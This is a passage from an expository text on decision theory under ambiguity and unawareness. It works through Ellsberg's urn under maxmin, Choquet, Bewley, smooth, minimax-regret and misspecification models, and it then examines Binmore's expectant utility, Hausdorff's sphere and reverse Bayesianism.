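Savage never published a reply to Ellsberg. According to Ellsberg, Savage deliberately violated his own axioms when Ellsberg tested him on such choices in February 1958. Savage had openly corrected his answers to Allais's gambles, but in his known letters and publications he neither denied Ellsberg's account nor described a similar correction.

De Finetti asked Savage about Ellsberg's criticism in March 1962. Savage answered that he had talked to Ellsberg at length and found him intelligent but "quite blind" to certain aspects of the subject. He also thought there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say, but found it hard to think clearly about it himself. Two months later he told the economist William Fellner, who had made a similar criticism, that Ellsberg's ideas were not a step forward for Savage's own normative purpose. Savage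 was then trying to persuade statisticians to use priors at all, so it was a bad time to concede that some priors might be vague.

Savage's letters show that he felt the difficulty himself. He told de Finetti that he could judge the probability of total war in the near future only very roughly. But he doubted that it would help to replace a probability with a lower and an upper one, the least and greatest values that a person's information allows. He thought two numbers would "at least double the vagueness", because the person would have to choose both. In 1963 he told Fellner that his assumptions were unsatisfactory in some ways, but that he did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones. He hoped he would recognize a better system if someone produced one. He died in 1971, more than a decade before the first fully axiomatized theories of this kind appeared.

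### Judging each act by its worst prior

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published one such theory, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. A person has a set of priors, *C*, instead of a single prior, and values each act at the lowest expected utility that any prior in the set gives it:

*V*(*f*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)).

For Ellsberg's urn, suppose that $100 has a utility of 100 and $0 a utility of 0. Every prior in the set gives red a probability of 1/3. The probability of blue, *b*, can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 − *b*.

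| Ticket | Expected utility | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Blue | 100*b* | 0, when *b* = 0 |
| Not red | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Not blue | 100(1 − *b*) | 33.3, when *b* = 2/3 |

She therefore makes the usual choices. She judges Blue as if the urn had no blue balls and Not blue as if it had 60 blue ones, so no single probability fits both choices.

However, Not blue is worth no more to her than Red, even though it wins whenever Red does and also wins on yellow. A smaller set of priors avoids this. If she rules out fewer than 18 or more than 42 blue balls as too far-fetched, *b* lies between 0.2 and 0.467. Blue is then worth 20 and Not blue 53.3, and she still makes the usual choices. She makes those choices with any set that includes values of *b* on both sides of 1/3.

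Savage's complaint about vagueness applies to the choice of 18 and 42, and outside the laboratory the choice of set can determine the decision. If the health official's set includes every value of *p* from 0 to 1, the vaccine's worst case is 30 deaths in a million, so she will reject it no matter how strong the evidence that the higher figure is unlikely. If her set runs from 0.1 to 0.25, the worst case is 9 deaths, and she will vaccinate. She can defend a range more easily than a single number, but she still has to justify its upper end.

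The theory gives up P2. Gilboa and Schmeidler worked with Anscombe and Aumann's version of Savage's theory, in which acts lead to lotteries with known odds. The axiom that corresponds to P2 in that version is independence: a person who likes *f* at least as much as *g* also likes a mixture of *f* and *h* at least as much as the same mixture of *g* and *h*.

With the full set of priors, a ticket on blue and a ticket on yellow are both worth 0. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin after drawing the ball, and a third ticket pays like the blue ticket on heads and like the yellow one on tails. The third ticket gives an even chance of $100 if the ball is not red, so it is worth 33.3 under every prior. Mixing the blue ticket with the yellow one therefore raises its value, while mixing it with another blue ticket would leave it worth 0. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective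 Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, think that nobody needs to be embarrassed by such preferences, since only the mixture with yellow removes the ambiguity. The maxmin theory therefore keeps independence only when *h* has the same result in every state. It adds the condition that an even mixture of two equally good acts is never worse than either.

### Weights that do not add up

Schmeidler's other theory, also published in 1989, keeps a single number for each event but drops the rule that the numbers for mutually exclusive events add up. A person who is wary of the unknown proportion might give these weights, written *v*:

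| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| red | 30/90 |
| blue | 18/90 |
| yellow | 18/90 |
| blue or yellow | 60/90 |
| red or blue | 48/90 |
| red or yellow | 48/90 |
| any colour | 1 |

Her separate weights for blue and yellow add up to 36/90, but her weight for the two together is 60/90. The difference of 24/90 reflects how little she knows about the proportion of blue to yellow. Red is worth 33.3, Blue 20, Not red 66.7 and Not blue 53.3, so she too makes the usual choices.

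She cannot calculate an expected value in the ordinary way, by multiplying each payoff by the weight of its state. A ticket that pays $100 whatever the colour would then be worth only 73.3, because the three single weights add up to 66/90. Schmeidler used a method that the French mathematician Gustave Choquet had devised in the 1950s. She starts with the least she can get, then adds each further gain, multiplied by the weight of the event that she gets at least that much. For an act that pays *x* on *A*, *y* on *B* and *z* on *C*, with *x* ≥ *y* ≥ *z*, the value is

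*z* + (*y* − *z*) · *v*(*A* or *B*) + (*x* − *y*) · *v*(*A*).

The certain $100 is now worth 100. A ticket that pays $100 on blue, $40 on red and nothing on yellow is worth 40 × 48/90 + 60 × 18/90 = 33.3.

Maxmin gives this ticket the same value if the number of blue balls can be anywhere from 18 to 42. The two theories differ for people who like ambiguity. For example, someone who gives blue and yellow a weight of 42/90 each, but "blue or yellow" only 60/90, prefers Blue to Red. Choquet's method can represent her preferences, but maxmin cannot, whatever the set of priors.

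In *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, Gilboa (1987) derived such weights in Savage's setting, without assuming known odds. He replaced P2 with a weaker axiom that compares improvements to different acts only when the acts rank the states in the same order. Red and Blue rank the colours differently, so the usual choices do not violate it. He also had to weaken P3. Under Savage's version, adding a possible colour to a winning ticket must make it strictly better. Gilboa requires only that a better consequence never makes an act worse.

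### Leaving some options unranked

The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that people keep P2 and give up completeness. In his theory, a person prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in her set. If her set includes every possible proportion of blue and yellow, she prefers Not red to Red, because Not red is worth 66.7 and Red is worth 33.3 under every prior. But she has no preference between Red and Blue, because Blue is worth anything from 0 to 66.7, depending on the prior. She also has no preference between Not red and Not blue.

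Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory in 1962 (quoted in Karni and Vierø, *Comparative Incompleteness*, 2020). Gilboa and colleagues add that the other main axioms help a person to reason. If she has a reason to prefer *f* to *g* and a reason to prefer *g* to *h*, transitivity lets her combine them into a reason to prefer *f* to *h*. Completeness only requires her to have a preference, without helping her find it.

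She still has to choose, and for this Bewley's theory needs a default, which is to keep what she has unless something else is better under every prior. She will refuse to swap a Red ticket for a Blue one, or a Blue ticket for a Red one. The theory therefore allows the usual choices but also the opposite ones, and it gives no guidance to someone who starts without a ticket.

Karni and Vierø measure how incomplete a person's beliefs about an event are by subtracting its lower probability from its upper one. The difference is 0 for red and 2/3 for blue. It is the width of the range of known chances of winning $100 that the person cannot rank against a bet on the event. In a simple investment model, they show that an investor with a wider range responds less to price changes and has a less predictable portfolio.

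In their 2010 paper, Gilboa and colleagues connect Bewley's theory to the maxmin rule. They call a choice objectively rational if the person can convince others that she is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. Bewley's rule describes the choices she can prove right. She settles the rest cautiously, taking an act with known odds unless she can prove that the ambiguous act is at least as good. Together with the other axioms, this caution leads to the maxmin rule with the same set of priors. For example, she cannot prove that Blue is at least as good as a known one-third chance of $100, so she takes the known chance. The caution is an extra assumption, and a bolder person with the same evidence could settle the remaining choices differently.

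### Putting probabilities on the priors

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less extreme rule in 2005, the smooth model. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, calls it the closest in spirit to ordinary expected utility. The person has a second probability, μ, which measures how likely she thinks each prior is to be the right one. She values an act at

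Σ μ(*p*) · φ(EU*ₚ*(*f*)),

where EU*ₚ*(*f*) is the act's expected utility under the prior *p*, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, she is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. If it bends downwards, like a square root, she dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from one prior to another.

Suppose she thinks the urn is equally likely to contain 0, 30 or 60 blue balls, and that φ is the square root. The expected utilities of Blue are then 0, 33.3 and 66.7. Their square roots are 0, 5.77 and 8.16, which average 4.65. Squaring this average converts it back to the original scale and gives 21.6.

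| Ticket | 0 blue | 30 blue | 60 blue | Plain average | Value with square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Blue | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 21.6 |
| Not red | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Not blue | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 63.7 |

She makes the usual choices, though she values Not blue almost as much as Not red. With a much more sharply curved function, φ(*x*) = −e^(−*x*), Blue would be worth only about 1.1, close to its maxmin value of 0.

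Her preferences among bets on the colours violate P2, but otherwise she departs only a little from Savage, and she has a probability for every possible mix of balls in the urn. This makes the smooth model a good description of someone who dislikes ambiguity, but it does not resolve Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler's objection. If she has no grounds for a probability of blue, she seems to have none for thinking that 0, 30 and 60 blue balls are equally likely.

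### Minimizing regret

Another rule, minimax regret, uses no probabilities for the unknown facts. An act's regret in a given state is how much less utility it yields than the best available act in that state. A person using the rule chooses the act whose greatest regret is smallest. According to Binmore, this was Savage's own candidate for decisions made in ignorance.

The economist Charles Manski defends this view in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* for public decisions in which the evidence only puts bounds on what each policy would achieve. Suppose that between 40 and 60 per cent of patients would recover with treatment A, and between 35 and 90 per cent with treatment B. A planner who looks only at the worst case chooses A, because 40 is more than 35. A planner who wants to minimize her greatest regret compares how far each treatment could fall short of the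 other. A could fall short by 90 − 40 = 50 points and B by 60 − 35 = 25 points, so she chooses B.

If she can treat different patients differently, she does better still by giving B to two thirds of them and A to the rest. If B is better by 50 points, the third who got A lose 50 points each, an average loss of 16.7 points across all patients. If A is better by 25 points, the two thirds who got B lose 25 points each, and the average loss is again 16.7. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. He also prefers regret to the usual tests in medical trials, which allow a 5 per cent chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, regardless of how much harm either mistake would do.

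Binmore rejects the rule outright because options that a person does not choose can change what she does choose. Ellsberg's urn can illustrate this. Suppose that Red pays $100 as before but Blue pays $120, and that each dollar has a utility of 1. For each ticket, regret is greatest when the urn has either no blue balls or 60. A third ticket, Yellow, pays $100 if the ball is yellow.

| Tickets on offer | Ticket | Regret with 0 blue | Regret with 60 blue | Greatest regret |
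|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and Blue | Red | 0 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Red and Blue | Blue | 33.3 | 0 | **33.3** |
| All three | Red | 33.3 | 46.7 | **46.7** |
| All three | Blue | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 |
| All three | Yellow | 0 | 80 | 80 |

She takes Blue when only Red and Blue are on offer, but takes Red when Yellow is also on offer, even though she has learned nothing about the urn and doesn't want Yellow. The rule conflicts with an assumption behind P1, that how a person ranks two acts doesn't depend on which other acts are available.

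A planner could reply that a new treatment changes what her patients stand to lose, so it should be allowed to affect her choice. This reply is plausible if she has to answer for missed opportunities, but less so for someone buying a ticket. The rule also fails to explain the usual choices. If Red and Blue both pay $100 and nothing else is on offer, each has a greatest regret of 33.3, so someone who follows the rule is indifferent between them. Manski claims only that the rule is reasonable, and he thinks nobody can show a choice to be optimal when each option is best in some state.

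### When every model may be wrong

So far the person has trusted that 30 of the balls are red. Outside such puzzles, every probability she can think of may come from a simplified model that is wrong in ways she cannot specify. Formenti distinguishes this worry, misspecification, from ambiguity, in which she trusts that one of the models on her list is correct but doesn't know which.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start with a set *Q* of models that the person has good reasons to take seriously. She also considers every other probability over the states, but the further it is from *Q*, the less it affects her decision. An act is worth

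min over *p* of [EU*ₚ*(*f*) + λ · min over *q* in *Q* of *R*(*p*‖*q*)].

Here *R*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · ln(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)), a standard measure of how far *p* is from *q*, and λ measures her confidence in her models. Let *Q* contain every urn with exactly 30 red balls, and let λ be 100. For the Red ticket, the calculation includes these cases:

| Probability of red | Expected utility | Penalty | Total |
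|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 0.25 | 25.0 | 1.6 | 26.6 |
| 0.155 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 23.7 |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 24.2 | 29.2 |

The lowest total is 23.7, so Red is worth 23.7 to her. Even a bet with supposedly known odds loses value, because she suspects that someone may have miscounted the red balls. Not red falls from 66.7 to 54.7. Blue is still worth 0, and Not blue is worth 23.7. She therefore makes the usual choices and, like someone following the maxmin rule, violates P2. As λ grows, her values approach the maxmin ones. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the additional probabilities a "protective belt" around her models.

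Her suspicion also matters more when the stakes are higher. It makes the $100 Red ticket worth 29 per cent less than it would be if she fully trusted the count. If the ticket paid $10 instead, the reduction would be only about 3 per cent, to 3.2.

Formenti's thesis of August 2026 builds on a newer version of this theory, which separates the fear that every model is wrong from the attitude to ambiguity among the models. A person who fears that every model is wrong therefore need not judge by the worst case among them. Formenti applies this version to games that people play repeatedly while seeing only part of what the others do. In the standard theory, such play can always settle at a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Formenti shows that this can fail when players randomize, because a player may distrust even a correct belief about the others.

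### The states are still given

In Ellsberg's urn problem, the states are obvious because the ball must be red, blue or yellow. In most decisions someone has to construct the list of states, and it can quickly grow out of proportion to the problem. Gilboa and colleagues consider Mary, who is deciding whether to leave her job for another. Suppose each job could turn out in ten ways. A state has to specify how both would turn out, so there are 100 states. Savage's acts include every way of assigning one of the ten results to each state, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ acts, although Mary has only two options. She will also never learn which state was true, because she will take only one of the jobs.

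Bewley's theory lets Mary leave most of these acts unranked. The maxmin and Choquet theories, like Savage's, require her to rank them all. But a person who follows any of these theories, minimizes regret, or looks only at the worst case, as the cook does, still considers only the listed states.

Even the protective belt contains only probabilities over states that the person has already listed. She can allow for too few red balls in the urn or for any mixture of blue and yellow. But if she has not thought of a green ball, none of the probabilities she considers gives green any chance, and she has not asked what her tickets would pay if someone drew one.

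## Binmore's extension to events without a probability

A person who has probabilities for everything she thought relevant may meet an event she had never considered and have to act before learning more about it. Binmore wrote *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* for this situation. He assumes that expected utility has served her well in a small world until a surprise leads her to ask new questions. She now has a finer list of events, but only her old probabilities. She may form probabilities for the new events with experience, though Binmore doesn't think this is guaranteed.

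### A Martian at the roulette table

Binmore imagines a blind Martian anthropologist sitting by a roulette wheel in a Monte Carlo casino. Everyone is betting on low (1 to 18) or high (19 to 36). The croupier calls out various things, but she hears chips change hands only after "low" or "high", so she ignores the rest. In time she gives "low" and "high" a probability of 1/2 each.

Then a new player starts betting on odd and even. The Martian now distinguishes four events: odd and low, odd and high, even and low, and even and high. Her old probabilities don't fix a value for any of them, since they are consistent with low numbers always being odd.

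Binmore calls an event measured if she already has a probability for it. Her measured events are low, high, the certain event and the impossible event. On a finite list of states, any event *E* then has

- an inner measure, which is the probability of the largest measured event contained in *E*,
- an outer measure, which is the probability of the smallest measured event that contains *E*.

The only measured event inside "odd and low" is the impossible one, so its inner measure is 0. The smallest measured event that contains it is "low", so its outer measure is 1/2. Binmore uses these two numbers as the event's lower and upper probabilities. They are also the least and greatest probabilities she could give the event without changing any probability she already has.

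| Event | Lower | Upper | Weighted average | With α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| odd and low | 0 | 1/2 | α/2 | 1/4 |
| odd | 0 | 1 | α | 1/2 |
| odd or high | 1/2 | 1 | (1 + α)/2 | 3/4 |

### Averaging the two bounds

The last two columns come from the Hurwicz rule, which turns the bounds into a single number:

π(*E*) = (1 − α) · lower(*E*) + α · upper(*E*), with α between 0 and 1.

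*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts that the economist Leonid Hurwicz put forward the idea in 1951, in notes for the Cowles Commission. In Binmore's version, the worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, and π(*E*) is the value of a ticket that pays the best prize if *E* happens and the worst if it doesn't. The decision-maker looks only at the lower bound if α is 0, like someone who follows the maxmin rule, and only at the upper bound if α is 1.

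Binmore argues for taking a weighted average by considering a ticket that wins only if *E* happens and a separate coin lands heads. If the coin lands heads with probability *h*, the ticket's lower and upper probabilities of winning are *h* times those of *E*, so its value should be *h* times that of a ticket that wins whenever *E* happens. Binmore proves that the Hurwicz rule follows if the value depends only on the two bounds, rises with them, and changes smoothly down to zero.

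In Ellsberg's urn, the measured events are red and not red, so blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. The Blue ticket is therefore worth 2α/3, and Not blue is worth 1/3 + 2α/3. Anyone with α below 1/2 makes the usual choices, preferring Red (1/3) to Blue and Not red (2/3) to Not blue. Someone with α equal to 1/2 is indifferent in both choices.

### Why the weights should be equal

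Binmore thinks that only α = 1/2 is rational. His main argument, put in terms of the casino, compares two tickets. The first wins if a fair coin lands heads. The second depends on a fair silver coin if the number is odd and a fair copper coin if it is even. Whatever the number, a single fair toss decides whether she wins, so Binmore thinks the tickets should be worth the same.

The first ticket is worth 1/2. The second is certain to win if both coins land heads and certain to lose if both land tails. Otherwise the result depends on whether the number is odd. Its lower probability is therefore 1/4 and its upper probability 3/4, and the Hurwicz rule values it at 1/4 + α/2. This equals 1/2 only if α is 1/2. (Binmore's own formula would give bounds of 0 and 1, because it overlooks the cases in which both coins agree, but the midpoint is the same.)

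The argument is weaker than it looks, because a person can be indifferent between the tickets without giving the two bounds equal weight, provided that she doesn't value every ticket by its inner and outer measures. Suppose that a cautious person uses the maxmin rule and takes the coins to be independent of the wheel. If odd has probability *q*, the second ticket wins with probability *q*/2 + (1 − *q*)/2, which is 1/2 for every *q*. She therefore values both tickets at 1/2, although she may think a plain bet on odd worthless. The chance of winning can fall to 1/4 only if the coins are linked to the number, a possibility that inner measure leaves open.

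### Expectant utility

The Hurwicz rule covers only tickets that pay the best prize or the worst. For prizes in between, Binmore replaces expected utility with a formula he calls expectant utility, to suggest that it is a stopgap until more information is available. He derives it from a version of the sure-thing principle and the requirement that a prize be worth the same whichever event it comes from.

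One can picture the formula as giving each event its own independent lottery. If the event's prize has utility *x*, the lottery pays the best prize with probability *x* and the worst prize otherwise. Once all the lotteries are settled, she holds a simple ticket that wins on some events and loses on the others, and the Hurwicz rule gives its value. Expectant utility is the average of these values, weighted by how likely each pattern of wins and losses is. If a gamble pays prizes worth *x* on *E* and *y* on *F*, and the worst prize otherwise, its expectant utility is

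*xy* · π(*E* or *F*) + *x*(1 − *y*) · π(*E*) + (1 − *x*)*y* · π(*F*).

When π is an ordinary probability, the terms in *xy* cancel and leave *x* · π(*E*) + *y* · π(*F*), which is the usual expected utility.

Now suppose that the Martian can win a prize worth 0.8 if the number is odd and one worth 0.4 if it is even. Her four events give sixteen patterns of wins and losses, and with the values of π from the table the sum reduces to

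α(*x* + *y*) + (1 − 2α)*xy*.

Binmore's 2009 book used a simpler rule, α-maximin. The decision-maker works out a gamble's expected utility under every probability that her information allows, then takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest values.

| α | Expectant utility | α-maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With α at 0, expectant utility values the gamble below the worse of its two prizes, even though she is certain to win one of them. Unequal weights also distort the value of bets for which she already had odds. If low and high both pay a prize worth 0.5 and α is 0.25, expectant utility values the gamble at 0.375.

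Binmore requires the new theory to agree with expected utility on the old events, and for the Martian's four events it does so only when α = 1/2. He treats that as a further reason for equal weights. It could equally be a reason to doubt the polynomial, because α-maximin gives the right answer of 0.5 whatever α is.

### Merging events that bring the same prize

In Savage's theory, "$100 if the number is 1, $100 if it is 3" is equivalent to "$100 if it is 1 or 3". Binmore states this equivalence as a separate postulate and rejects it, because accepting it would bring back ordinary probability.

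To see why, take a prize worth *x* that she wins if either *E* or *F* happens, where the two can't both happen. If she merges them into one event, the gamble is worth *x* · π(*E* or *F*). If she keeps them apart, the formula gives

*x*² · π(*E* or *F*) + *x*(1 − *x*) · (π(*E*) + π(*F*)).

The two values are equal only if

*x*(1 − *x*) · (π(*E* or *F*) − π(*E*) − π(*F*)) = 0.

If some prize lies strictly between the worst and the best, *x*(1 − *x*) is not zero, so π must add up like a probability. The rest of the polynomial then reduces to expected utility.

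Binmore rejects the postulate because a surprise also unsettles what the decision-maker counts as a prize. He treats a prize as a set of similar states of mind, and which of them she ends up in may depend on the event that brought it, so two descriptions of a gamble that look equivalent may not be equivalent to her. But he still allows merging when every prize is the best or the worst. He says this may seem more intuitive if those prizes are extreme states of mind outside normal experience, but his main reason is to stay close to the orthodox theory. That reason is one of convenience, and it leaves the theory dependent on a distinction between extreme and ordinary prizes that has little independent support.

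The postulate does have a use in his theory. She can merge freely on the measured events and no others, so we can tell from her choices which events belonged to her old small world.

### Thirty-six numbers that add up to nine

With equal weights, each of the Martian's four events gets 1/4, so π is an ordinary probability in this case, which Binmore calls unusual. If she learns that the wheel has 36 numbers, each number has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1/2. Each number therefore gets 1/4, and the 36 values sum to 9 instead of 1.

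The comparisons between events are odd too. A ticket that wins on any number from 1 to 17 is worth 1/4, the same as a ticket on 1 alone. A ticket on 1 and 19 is worth 1/2, because the whole wheel is the only measured event that contains both numbers. She therefore prefers the ticket on those two numbers to the ticket on seventeen. Her old probabilities are consistent with a wheel on which only 1 and 19 ever come up, but they give her no reason to expect one.

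For prizes in between, the value of a gamble also depends on how finely she describes the wheel. If she wins a prize worth 0.5 when the number is odd, the gamble is worth 0.25 with four events and equal weights. When the 36 numbers are listed separately, each of the eighteen odd numbers gets its own imaginary lottery, and almost every pattern includes a winning low number and a winning high one, so the value rises to about 0.499.

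The problem extends to prizes she is certain to get. If every one of the 36 numbers brings a prize worth 0.4, the polynomial gives

½ · (0.4¹⁸ + 1 − 0.6¹⁸) ≈ 0.5.

Equal weights therefore keep the theory consistent with expected utility when she splits each old event in two, as the Martian did, but not when she splits it into three or more equally unfamiliar parts.

Binmore answers worries about how the states are described by calling the choice of states a matter of "modeling convenience". The Martian has thought of only four events, but one could go on to distinguish the 36 numbers, the physical states of the wheel, or the quantum states of the universe. Such refinements are harmless in ordinary probability theory, because the probabilities of the parts always add up to the probability of the whole. Only some of them are harmless in Binmore's theory. He shows that adding an independent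 lottery, such as Savage's series of coin tosses, leaves every value unchanged under the Hurwicz rule. But splitting events according to new questions about the wheel, which is the kind of split the theory is meant for, can change the values.

### The geometric mean

By 2017 Binmore also allowed a geometric mean,

π(*E*) = lower(*E*)^(1 − α) · upper(*E*)^α,

and found it more attractive. One reason is that it has ambiguity aversion built in. With equal weights, Ellsberg's Blue ticket is worth √(0 × 2/3) = 0 and Not blue is worth √(1/3 × 1) ≈ 0.58. Red and Not red are still worth 0.33 and 0.67, so she makes the usual choices. The other reason is that Bayes' rule survives for updating the upper and lower probabilities. The geometric mean also passes the test with the extra coin, since multiplying both bounds by *h* multiplies it by *h*. The 2016 proof excludes it only by requiring the value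 to change smoothly down to zero.

But the geometric mean gives a ticket on any event with a lower probability of 0 a value of 0. The Martian would give nothing for a ticket on odd or a ticket on even, although one of them is certain to win. She would also value the ticket with the silver and copper coins at √(1/4 × 3/4) ≈ 0.43, and so would prefer the single coin. Binmore had derived equal weights from her indifference between those two tickets, so someone who adopts the geometric mean cannot use that argument.

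### Hausdorff's sphere

Binmore wants his theory to work even if it makes no sense to give some events a probability, and he supports this possibility with a theorem that the mathematician Felix Hausdorff published in 1914. Such an event would have no probability to discover, whereas one might think that "odd" has a probability the Martian doesn't know yet, since an engineer could examine the wheel.

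Bingham (2010) states the result in *Finite Additivity Versus Countable Additivity*. One can divide the surface of a sphere, apart from a countable set of points, into three sets *A*, *B* and *C* such that *A* can be rotated to cover exactly *B*, or *C*, or *B* and *C* together. Suppose that a point lands on the sphere at random, and that rotating a set doesn't change its probability. Then *A*, *B* and *C* must each have probability 1/3. But *A* must also have the same probability as "*B* or *C*", which is 2/3.

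The British statistician George Barnard raised this example in 1959, in the discussion after Savage's London lecture, and asked what de Finetti would say about it. Savage imagined someone with opinions about where on earth a meteorite is, who may be "so rash as to blurt out" that he considers sets of the same shape and size equally probable. Hausdorff's example shows that if this person has a probability for every set, he must give different probabilities to some pairs that differ only by a rotation. Savage added that talk of all the subsets of a sphere made him dizzy, and that in practice it is enough to have probabilities for fairly simple shapes.

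This reply seems sufficient, because Hausdorff proved that nobody can have both a probability for every set and perfect symmetry, and a person may give up the symmetry. The conflict doesn't arise on a line or a plane, where the mathematician Stefan Banach showed in 1923 that one can extend length and area to every bounded set if one requires only finite additivity. It can't arise at the roulette table either, because on a finite list of states one can always extend the old probabilities to all the new events. The Martian could give odd any probability from 0 to 1 without contradiction, but she has no reason to choose one, which is the problem of missing evidence again.

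At the same meeting, the statistician I. J. Good suggested equating probability with outer measure (his term was "exterior measure") for sets like Hausdorff's. Barnard objected that the resulting probabilities would not add up. Good answered that this was all right, since it made no difference for measurable sets and nobody was interested in the others in practice.

Good's suggestion amounts to setting α to 1. Hausdorff's three sets would each get 1, while Binmore's equal weights give 1/2 to each set and 1/2 to each pair. Good could ignore this result because he had only mathematical curiosities in mind. But Binmore's unmeasured events include ordinary ones that people might bet on. At the casino, a ticket on odd and a ticket on even would each be worth as much as a certain win under Good's rule.

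### Other theories with probabilities for only some events

Binmore's measured events have to form an algebra, which means that a person who has probabilities for two events also has one for both happening together. Kopylov, in *Subjective Probabilities on "Small" Domains*, drops this requirement. His example is an urn with 100 balls in four colours. A person knows only that 60 balls are black or green and that 60 are black or yellow, so she also knows that 40 are red or yellow and 40 are red or green. But she doesn't know how many are green, the only colour in both "black or green" and "red or green".

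Inner measure would lose information here. No single colour has a known probability, so the only event inside "black" with a known probability is the impossible one, and the inner measure of "black" is 0. But 60 balls are black or green, and at most 40 are green because only 40 are red or green, so at least 20 must be black.

In *Ambiguity, Measurability and Multiple Priors*, Amarante (2003) finds the same pattern with sets of priors. Two priors can both assign probability 1/2 to "*a* or *b*" and to "*b* or *c*", while one assigns 1/8 to *b* and the other assigns 3/8.

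Kopylov adapts Savage's axioms so that they apply only to acts that depend on events with known or settled probabilities, and he shows how to identify those events from a person's choices. She maximizes expected utility when choosing among these acts, and the theory puts no conditions on how she chooses among the rest. This avoids Binmore's paradoxes, but the Martian can't use the theory to decide what to do about the new player's bets.

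*Expected Balanced Uncertain Utility* (Grant, Roorda and Yang, 2024) does give a way to value the remaining acts. It replaces each act with its envelope, which assigns to each measured event the set of consequences that might follow. For the gamble worth 0.8 on odd and 0.4 on even, the Martian's envelope assigns the set {0.4, 0.8} to both low and high. In one version of the theory, she values each set by a weighted average of its worst and best members. If the worst member has a weight of 0.75, the gamble is worth 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5, compared with 0.46 under Binmore's polynomial.

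Under this version, a certain prize worth 0.4 is worth 0.4 however many numbers she lists, because the envelope contains nothing else. Merging events with the same prize makes no difference either. The values of simple bets are still not additive, though. With equal weights, a ticket on any single number is worth 1/4, so the 36 tickets are worth 9 in total.

The theory also needs a richer set of measured events than the Martian has, with one for every probability from 0 to 1. A separate randomizing device could supply them. But the theory lets the weight on the worst case vary with how good the act is, and it accommodates choices like those Allais put to Savage.

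In its general form, the theory allows a person to choose an act that pays less in every state. Suppose one act may pay 0, 8, 9 or 10, and another pays 0.01 whenever the first pays 0, and 10.01 otherwise. If she can learn nothing from her measured events about which payment will occur, she can compare the acts only by their sets of possible payments, {0, 8, 9, 10} and {0.01, 10.01}. She may prefer the first act because most of its possible payments are high. Grant and colleagues see no ground for ruling this out, since on their account she knows an act only through its envelope. But anyone who can list the states and what each act pays in them can see that the second act is better.

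## Theories in which the list of states can grow

Binmore's rule applies immediately after a surprise. Once a person has had time to think, she may want to assign ordinary probabilities to her new list of states. She then has to decide what to do with her old probabilities, and Bayes' rule provides no method for this.

Suppose someone has seen only red and blue balls come out of an urn, and she gives red a probability of 0.6 and blue 0.4. If green was on her list with probability 0, Bayes' rule leaves it at 0 whatever else she learns. If a green ball is then drawn, Bayes' rule requires dividing by P(green), which is 0, so she can't use the rule to update. If green was never on her list, P(green) doesn't exist. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, object that the set of states a Bayesian considers possible can only shrink as she learns, although people often get used to possibilities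 they once could not have conceived of.

### Unawareness and zero probability

Never having thought of a green ball is different from thinking that one is impossible. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that a person who gives green a probability of zero is certain that the ball will not be green, and would bet everything she owns against green. Someone who has never thought of green has no opinion about "not green" either. Schipper uses this difference to detect unawareness from choices, treating a person as unaware of an event if she acts as if both the event and its complement were null. Nobody with an ordinary probability for the event could do that, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. An investigator has to be careful when testing for unawareness, because offering someone a bet on green makes her aware of it.

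A list of states can be incomplete or too coarse. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2016) gives the example of a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. If the planner doesn't think of a tsunami, his list is incomplete, and he has to add a state. If he thinks of a tsunami but not of the direction it might come from, his list is too coarse, and he has to split an existing state. Philosophers and economists call the first change expansion and the second refinement.

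Dietrich also separates things a person merely overlooks from things she is unable to imagine. A cook may overlook how salty a dish will be, but she is unable to imagine a flavour unlike any she has tasted. Many famous surprises had merely been overlooked. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) mentions that in 2005 the bank Lehman Brothers took a temporary 5 per cent fall in house prices as its worst case. Anyone could have imagined a fall of 20 per cent without a new concept.

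### Building the states from acts and consequences

Savage took the list of states as given, whereas Karni and Vierø construct it from the acts that a person thinks she can choose and the consequences she knows about. Each state specifies which consequence each act would have.

One of their examples is Columbus, who could plan for shipwreck or for reaching India but not for finding a new continent. A patron who can send a ship west or round Africa, and who thinks each voyage would either reach India or fail, has four states, one for each combination of the two voyages' outcomes.

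| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship sent west | India | India | fails | fails |
| Ship sent round Africa | India | fails | India | fails |

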